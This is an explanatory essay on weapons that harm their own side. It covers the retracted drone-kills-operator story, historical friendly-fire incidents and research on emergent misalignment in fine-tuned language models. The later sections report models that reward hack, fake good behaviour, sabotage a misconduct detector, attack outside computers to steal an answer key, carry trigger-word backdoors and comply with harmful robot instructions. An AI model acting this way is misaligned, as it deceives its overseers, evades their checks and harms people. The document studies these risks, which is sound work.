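The most famous example of a weapon turning on its operator never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. An AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each attack. In Hamilton's account, quoted by the defence news site The War Zone, the drone got points for destroying the sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed him. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower he used to command it.

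The story spread quickly online, and some news outlets reported it as fact. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Defense One that the service had not run any such simulation (*USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*, 2023). The society then told Vice that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to know the outcome was plausible.

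In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out where the thought experiment came from. But it concluded that there was no evidence for the claim, since the original source had withdrawn it. The story is therefore not evidence that a machine has turned on its operators, even in a simulation.

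As a thought experiment, it resembles Russell's coffee robot. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys scores 7. If it kills the operator and then destroys every site, it scores 10. A 5-point penalty for killing him lowers that score to 5, so the drone does better by obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that instead can still score 10.

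Destroying the tower helps the drone score points only if the drone may attack when it receives no signal. According to the society's summary, which Willison (2023) reproduced, the human gave the final "go/no go". If the drone's weapons stay locked until a "go" arrives, and only approved attacks earn points, the drone scores 0 if it destroys the tower at the start. Designers must also decide whether a jammed sentry may attack without approval. An army that expects to lose contact with its drones may prefer to allow it.

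Requiring approval removes the drone's reason to silence the operator, but the drone could still gain by deceiving him. If it sent him misleading pictures of the three forbidden sites, he might approve all ten attacks, which would raise its score from 7 to 10.

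## Weapons that have struck their own side, and the safeguards against it

Hamilton's drone was imaginary, but armies and navies had lost people to their own weapons long before any weapon used AI. The best-documented cases involve a torpedo, an air defence system and an anti-aircraft gun.

### The torpedo that sank USS Tang

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes and found that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first ran straight towards a damaged transport ship 900 yards away. The second turned sharply left as soon as it came out of the tube. The crew went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after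 launch. Nine of the 87 men on board survived.

The Mark 18 torpedo couldn't detect ships. It was supposed to hold a set course and explode on contact with whatever it hit, so its failure was a malfunction rather than a targeting error. The report doesn't identify the part that failed. The wreck was on the seabed, and the captain wrote his account from memory after about a year as a prisoner of war.

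The torpedo did have a safeguard, a minimum arming distance. As it moved forward, the water turned a small impeller that drove a train of gears, which armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at the torpedo's normal speed of 29 knots. This protects a submarine from a torpedo that hits something just outside the tube. But in 20 seconds the torpedo would have covered about 325 yards, so it was already armed when it came back.

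An arming distance of 400 yards would probably have saved the submarine Tang and still allowed every shot it fired that night, since the closest target was 600 yards away. But a torpedo that ran in a full circle more than about 130 yards across would travel over 400 yards, so it would be armed when it returned.

The Navy was therefore developing a device to disable circling torpedoes. Such a device typically tracks the torpedo's heading and stops the motor or blocks the warhead if the torpedo turns too far from its launch course. It works best with its own sensor, because if it shared a gyroscope with the steering and that gyroscope broke, it could register a circle as a straight line. Modern torpedoes that home in on ships are harder to safeguard this way, because they have to turn sharply to chase a target.

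Tang may not have been the only submarine lost this way. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* says that a circling torpedo also sank Tullibee in March 1944, but the damage report says only that there is evidence of this.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar and computers to track objects in the air and guide missiles towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft.

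The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

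The "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system should have prevented this. A battery sends out a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns the correct reply. Coalition aircraft could be identified by an unencrypted code, Mode 1, or an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. It could use Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The Patriot software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

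British and American investigators emphasized different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training or procedures. One of the five was "autonomous Patriot battery operation". People decided to fire the missile, and "autonomous" meant only that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

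On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made the people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Three matching reports are much weaker evidence if they all come from the same kind of radar and software making the same mistake. The published summary did not explain how the mistake arose.

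Between these two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

Both shootdowns were cases of mistaken identity, although a transponder malfunction contributed to the first. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

### Why a small error rate led to so many wrong shots

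The Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. The risk to each coalition flight was still small, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500.

Let F be the number of friendly flights, e the chance that the system attacks a friendly aircraft on any one flight, and M the number of enemy missiles it attacks. The share of its attacks that hit its own side is:

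F × e / (F × e + M)

With F = 41,000, e = 1/20,500 and M = 9, this gives 2/11, or 18%. For a share of 1%, the system would have had to attack only one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights. It would be very difficult to show in peacetime tests that a weapon is that reliable. In a war with many more enemy missiles, the same software would have had a much lower share.

### How operators came to trust the Patriot

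In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that automation had left the Patriot's operators with a job they could hardly do. In automatic mode, the computer identifies targets and can fire once an operator has put the system into its ready state. The operator can then only veto an attack, usually within a few seconds.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had longer. The British board says they had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight. Even a minute should have been enough to save the Tornado. The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

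They had little reason to wait. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms. Without their communications equipment, they also could not see the wider air traffic, which might have made them suspicious.

This trust had developed over more than a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia. A congressional report put the system's overall success rate below 9%, but the Army became so confident in automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision about the Tornado. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing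 that said officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

The Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but it kept promising that a technical fix was close instead of warning operators. Crews did not know how the software tended to fail, so they could not tell when to doubt it.

More distrust of instruments wouldn't necessarily have helped. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their instruments and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

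The time pressure can be far worse than it was in Kuwait. In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence system had about ten seconds to interpret their radar data before they shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. They had tried to get authorisation but could not reach their commanders. Iran said that the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests that a person classified the plane, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have confused them.

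After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", according to an Army specialist quoted by Bode and Watts. People can also die when a defensive weapon doesn't fire. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*).

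### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, the South African army was holding a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's account. Eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, each with two 35-millimetre barrels, stood 20 metres apart in a line and were firing north at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

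Early reports made it sound as if a robot had gone out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch. It quoted Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on air defence upgrades in the 1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and he suspected that both the software and the safeguards had failed.

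Others doubted from the start that a software glitch was to blame. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, who called the incident "a very tragic accident, but it is not a robot gone out of control". He thought a jammed shell had probably set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

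The official inquiry found a different mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) adds that the military and the police ruled out software and human negligence.

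Lekota's account of the gun's settings makes a software fault less likely. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries. On the day of the accident, however, the crews had set all the guns to manual and clamped the barrels in position, so those boundaries probably couldn't have stopped the swing either.

Steel end-stops can also limit a gun's firing arc mechanically, by blocking it from turning past a chosen angle whatever its software or motors do. Young told Engelbrecht that end-stops seemed to have been missing at Lohatla, and he considered this negligence. The nearest crew was at 90 degrees to the direction of fire. If a stop had held the gun at 60 degrees, its shells would have passed more than 10 metres in front of them.

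The public accounts leave this question open. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald demanded publication of the completed inquiry and asked about the pins that limit the gun's firing area. The number of shots is also uncertain. Lekota first told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, but a barrel of this type fires only about nine a second. Engelbrecht's figure is eight shells in two seconds.

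The official finding is more convincing than the software theory because it identifies a specific broken part and similar damage in other guns. But that damage also makes the verdict of no negligence harder to accept, because somebody should probably have noticed that a fifth of the army's guns had sheared pins.

### Drones and uncrewed boats since 2024

Drones have made enemy interference much easier to observe. Many long-range drones navigate by satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can transmit stronger false signals, a technique called spoofing. If a drone has to fly 300 kilometres west and false signals make it calculate a position 50 kilometres too far west, it will dive 50 kilometres short of its target, even though its software is working normally and nobody has changed its orders.

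Ukraine uses spoofing against Russian attack drones. After a raid by 188 drones in November 2024, its air force reported that five had flown towards Belarus, Russia's ally. Spoofing is a likely reason, but it can be hard to prove from a drone's path. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said electronic interference had sent them off course, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate.

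That night, something also hit a house in the Polish village of Wyryki, damaging the roof but hurting nobody. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that it was a missile from a Polish F-16 whose guidance had failed, and that safety devices in the fuze had kept the warhead from arming. If the report is right, the kind of safeguard that did not protect Tang worked here, although an unarmed missile can still kill someone it falls on.

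Soldiers in Ukraine have also jammed or shot down their own side's small drones, since these rarely carry identification transponders. It is much less clear how often drones have hit the troops who launched them, because neither army publishes figures on this.

Larger, better-equipped forces still shoot down their own aircraft, as happened in 2003. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the plane for a missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

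Uncrewed boats have had accidents without firing anything. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Reuters attributed the problems to software glitches and human error.

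| Incident | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| USS Tang, 1944 | torpedo circled back | malfunction |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software and crew took it for a missile | mistaken identity, helped by a broken transponder |
| F/A-18 near Karbala, 2003 | two batteries and a command centre took it for a missile | mistaken identity |
| Lohatla, 2007 | part of the gun's turning mechanism broke | malfunction |
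| F/A-18 over the Red Sea, 2024 | cruiser's crew took it for a missile | mistaken identity |
| Russian drones towards Belarus, 2024 | probably false navigation signals | enemy interference |
| House in Wyryki, 2025 | missile guidance reportedly failed | malfunction |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | software glitches and human error | malfunction |

The remaining possibility is that a weapon attacks its operators on its own initiative, but no investigation of these incidents is known to have found that. This record is good evidence that ordinary failures are enough to kill people. We can infer little from it about weapons that plan or learn, because the machines in the deadliest cases could not plan or learn in any way that might have given them a reason to attack their operators.

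### Safeguards that an enemy can exploit

Some safeguards work without any signal from outside. A minimum arming distance depends on the weapon's own movement, an end-stop is a piece of metal, and a torpedo's anti-circling device measures only the torpedo's own turning. Because these safeguards give an enemy no signal to jam or imitate, adding them doesn't make the weapon easier to interfere with.

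A self-destruct timer is almost as secure, because the enemy can try to wait until it runs out but can't use it to prolong an attack. Many anti-aircraft shells blow themselves up after several seconds so that they don't fall intact on the troops below. A timer like this would have made no difference at Lohatla, where a shell needed only about two hundredths of a second to reach the next gun. Timers are more useful for weapons that stay active longer. A Hague convention of 1907 required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

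Relying on identification signals can make a weapon easier for an enemy to interfere with. If the weapon holds fire on anything that sends a simple friendly code, an enemy can record the code and send it too. Encryption makes this much harder, but a friendly aircraft then needs the right key as well as a working transponder. The armed forces also have to decide how a battery should treat aircraft that send no signal. A battery that treats them all as hostile will shoot down friendly aircraft with broken transponders, but one that never fires on them will let enemy aircraft through if they switch their transponders off.

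Remote human authorisation needs a radio link, so designers face the same choice about jamming as they do with a sentry gun. A remote abort or self-destruct command also needs a link, and an enemy who learns the command could use it to disable the whole fleet. A crew beside the launcher can give authorisation without a radio link, but some of the weapon's failures could harm them.

Geographical limits are only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Software can prevent a drone from attacking outside a certain area, but spoofing, the use of false radio signals, could make it calculate that a friendly base lies inside that area. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's own measured movements, can't be misled by such signals, but its errors grow with time, so long flights may need a wide safety margin.

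Even a safe shutdown can create a hazard. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats in a US Navy exercise had rejected their commands and stopped in the water, as their fail-safe required. Other vessels then had to avoid them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often think it does.

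The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Read literally, this settles part of the jamming problem, since a weapon that can neither finish within those limits nor contact an operator would have to stop.

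Designers must also minimise the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The directive's list of possible causes includes human error, software faults, jamming, spoofing and enemy cyberattacks, so it covers all the types of failure in the table. Weapons need protection against tampering, and their controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers have to work out how to meet both requirements at once, because the directive doesn't specify the engineering.

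Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or overwhelming attacks by firing at materiel targets such as missiles. This exemption would seem to cover a system used like the Patriot, the type of weapon with the best-known record of shooting down friendly aircraft. Such a system would still need testing, but it could avoid the senior review.

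### Missing hours and secret reports

A proper comparison between weapons and household robots would need the number of serious failures per hour of operation, but armed forces don't publish reliable totals of how long their weapons have been switched on, with or without friendly troops nearby. The Patriot's 18% is a share of the times it fired, not a rate per hour. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that this figure led a general to order a special review of the operators' part in the shootdowns. But it is a very rough estimate of how the system would do in another similar war, because two wrong shots in 11 give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

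Secrecy makes the record incomplete, and nobody can correct for the gaps. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot investigation and classified the full report. Outsiders know about the Tornado because two people died and two allied governments investigated. If a sentry gun fires at empty ground beside its own patrol and kills nobody, there may be no public report.

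## Whether training an AI system to do harm makes it harmful more widely

The last premise of the built-to-harm argument is that training a machine to do harm may make it more harmful in other ways. The evidence on this comes from language models, not from the record of past weapons, which can't test it.

Companies often adapt these models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. This is much cheaper than training a new model. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot for mortgage questions can take a model that has already learned from a large part of the internet and adjust its parameters until its answers resemble those in a few thousand examples. But the same parameters also produce all the model's other answers, so training on mortgage questions can change what it writes about cooking or marriage.

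Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated matters too, a side effect called emergent misalignment.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first made public in February 2025. They collected 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security. Each was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but did not warn the user about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it.

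The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on these examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, which the original model rarely did.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, although the training examples contained no such claims or advice.

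The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a more capable model, where it reached about 50%, and was almost absent in weaker models. The fine-tuned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test based only on refusals could have missed the problem.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. It is therefore not an estimate for ordinary conversations. On the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for a model whose only new training was in writing bad code. But these were written answers, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

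### The same code, openly requested

Betley and colleagues also trained models on other sets of examples to find out what caused the effect.

| Training examples | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code for users who asked for ordinary code | 20% on the eight questions |
| Secure code | nothing similar |
| The same insecure code for users who asked for it, for example to teach a class | nothing similar |
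| Compliance with harmful requests | nothing similar, though the model obeyed more harmful requests |

The comparison with openly requested code is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request differed. Writing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the wider misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent its training examples imply. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program is a betrayal, even though writing the same flaw for a teacher who asked for it would be helpful.

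This matters for weapons because an army would probably present its training examples as legitimate. Suppose each example contains a commander's lawful order to attack an enemy tank, followed by the attack. The commander is more like the teacher than the deceived programmer, so a model trained this way might learn to attack tanks without becoming malicious in general.

The comparison is imperfect, since insecure code is harmless in a classroom but a lawful attack still kills people. An army could also undermine its own training examples by accident. If a simulator gives a point for every destroyed vehicle and doesn't check for ambulances, the model may learn to hit ambulances even though its instructions forbid it. Such training would be closer to the original experiment, in which the flaws in the code were hidden.

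### Models that learned to cheat

A simulator like that would teach the model to cheat, and Anthropic has studied what else models learn when this happens. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, The Decoder's report on the company's November 2025 study, describes how researchers gave a model hints about reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing tasks properly. They then trained it on real programming tasks.

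The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be well-behaved. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct. Further training with human feedback improved its behaviour in chat but not in programming.

Models that the researchers strictly warned against cheating during training became the most misaligned, while those given explicit permission to cheat became much less so. As in the experiment with openly requested code, bad behaviour spread less when the training presented it as acceptable.

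In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with one of Anthropic's larger models and 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside companies' computers to steal an answer key, even after it had described those computers as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

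But the model appeared to behave well when nothing was scoring it, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking during training contributed to recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators of that attack had not examined how the agents were trained, so this is a plausible guess.

The behaviour looks more like what Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone did than like a general hatred of people. A weapon trained this way might harm its operators only if they kept it from getting a high score.

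### Why harmful training spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and harmful training makes it act more like the bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found patterns inside models that correspond to a "toxic persona" and grow stronger after training on insecure code. The study also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded the model's own wrong answers. The model had no harmful text to copy, which suggests that the bad character was already in it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a similar explanation.

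*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to erosion of the safety training that companies give models before release. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never had such training. But that model's exact rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret. It responded to every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and wider misconduct were difficult to tell apart.

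Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the average training example in the model's internal representation. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A correlation of −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted the order of the answers by harm.

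In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which often led it to choose numbers like 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists. GPT-4o gave the most harmful answers when the test questions had the same format as the lists.

The explanations imply different risks from a weapon. If closeness matters most, training it to attack one kind of target would first affect similar decisions, such as whether to attack another kind. That could endanger soldiers working within range. If the training brings out a bad character, the weapon might also lie in its reports to headquarters.

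*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested. It also criticises reporting a single rate of misconduct, because two models with the same rate may misbehave in different ways. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misconduct and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one.

### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein made the largest attempt to repeat the original result, collecting more than a million answers from GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. They asked the models to complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting him.

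The effect appeared again in GPT-4o but was much less common in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 downloadable models twice on each kind of code, with different random settings. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly worse both times than copies trained on secure code. Three more did so once.

Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, but the effect has also appeared in models smaller than the robot model π0.7, which has about five billion. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The type of training example probably matters as well as the size of the model.

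Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice. Training it on 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the effect quickly and make the model resistant to more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed.

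Training an AI system to do harm makes some models harmful more widely, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. An army couldn't assume that its own model was safe just because similar training hadn't had this effect on another.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven runs that led to misconduct, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill. In one run, a DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only later. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic, because the skill and the misconduct were harder to separate in the model they followed. Stopping early also made little difference to how Qwen3-235B behaved when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour.

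Developers can also reduce the effect by adding harmless examples. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect. In the same study, a small amount of harmless training afterwards reduced the misconduct, even when that training was about a different subject.

Anthropic uses the permission method, which its researchers call inoculation prompting, when it trains its Claude models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that another team used it to reduce one model's misconduct from about 20% to about 3%. Certain prompts could still bring much of the misconduct back. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a related approach, fine-tuning a model on artificial documents, and found that it did not protect the model from the wider effects of reward hacking.

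*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites research on three remedies that made misconduct rarer, though certain triggers, including harmless prompts, could still produce it. Betley and colleagues had already trained models to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. This is a serious problem for weapons testing, because a weapon could pass every test on the range and then malfunction in combat if its trigger occurs only in battle.

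### Military models and robots

No one seems to have published a test of emergent misalignment in a model trained for military tasks. The nearest work is on refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public models and three military ones refused soldiers' questions. They also made a military model refuse less and measured whether it still did its other tasks well. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests existing models on military doctrine and counts every refusal as a failure.

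Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry could accidentally make a model deceptive and dangerous by fine-tuning it to refuse less. The original experiment gives little support for that example, since models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misconduct. Such models might still obey an order they should have refused.

There also seems to be no published test on a model that controls a robot. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) comes closest, because such agents work with images as well as text.

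Results from text may not apply to robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave harmful instructions to seven leading models, first as text requests and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot in a simulator. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the instructions to the simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the instructions on a real robot. Some models didn't identify the hazard, while others identified it and acted anyway.

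Sun and colleagues tested ordinary models that had no harmful training, so their results aren't evidence of emergent misalignment. They show that a robot can carry out harmful instructions without it. They also mean that a weapon's maker couldn't rule out wider misconduct by questioning the model in a chat window.

### Weapons that can't generalise in this way

All these experiments used models with broad knowledge of human behaviour. Many weapons contain no such model. A simple target-recognition program takes an image and outputs a label, such as "tank", "truck" or "person". If its training examples label ambulances as tanks, it may make the same mistake with other white vans, and people could die. But the program can't deceive its commander or advise anyone to hire a hitman, because it has no knowledge of deception or crime for the training to bring out.

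The premise therefore doesn't apply to a heat-seeking missile or a sentry gun with fixed rules. The other premises of the built-to-harm argument are unaffected.

### General-purpose models in the armed forces

Future weapons may be less limited. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, a system from the American company Scout AI that uses a vision-language-action model to coordinate a ground vehicle and several drones. Fury therefore presumably starts with much of the broad knowledge that a target-recognition program lacks.

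TechSpot, citing Wired, describes a demonstration in which AI agents sent an off-road vehicle to a chosen position, launched its drones and directed them to an unarmed truck. One drone detonated an explosive charge on impact, and no human intervened during the attack. OECD's *Scout AI Raises $100M to Develop Autonomous Warfare AI System* (2026) reports that Scout AI raised the money to develop Fury for use on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Attacking a parked truck in a demonstration is very different from combat, but investors evidently expect armies to buy such systems.

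The Pentagon has also held a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal. Google's proposal was successful, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review.

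A general-purpose model in a weapons programme doesn't necessarily control the weapon. OpenAI joined the contest as a partner of two defence companies. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites sources who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not select targets or operate the swarm. The model could still do harm by mistranslating an order, but it would have far fewer opportunities than one that chose the targets.

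Most of the known military use is further from the battlefield. iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, based on Reuters reporting from February 2026, says that OpenAI's tools had become available to more than three million Defense Department employees on an unclassified network, and that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions. Soldiers and officials normally use such networks for administration, so a misaligned model there might produce a dishonest report but couldn't fire a gun. By the end of August, the portal providing these tools offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

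The Pentagon also wants these models on classified networks, where the work can include planning missions and targeting weapons. Anthropic's models were already available there through other companies, but its executives told officials that they didn't want the models to target weapons autonomously. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to replace Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy "military-tuned frontier AI models".

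The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models directly on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by the Greek news site MyPortal. Training a model on a factual report about an air strike is very different from training it to carry one out. But these models would have the broad knowledge that can allow harmful training to affect their behavior in other areas. If the Pentagon later fine-tuned one to select targets, it would have no published experiment on such a model to guide it.
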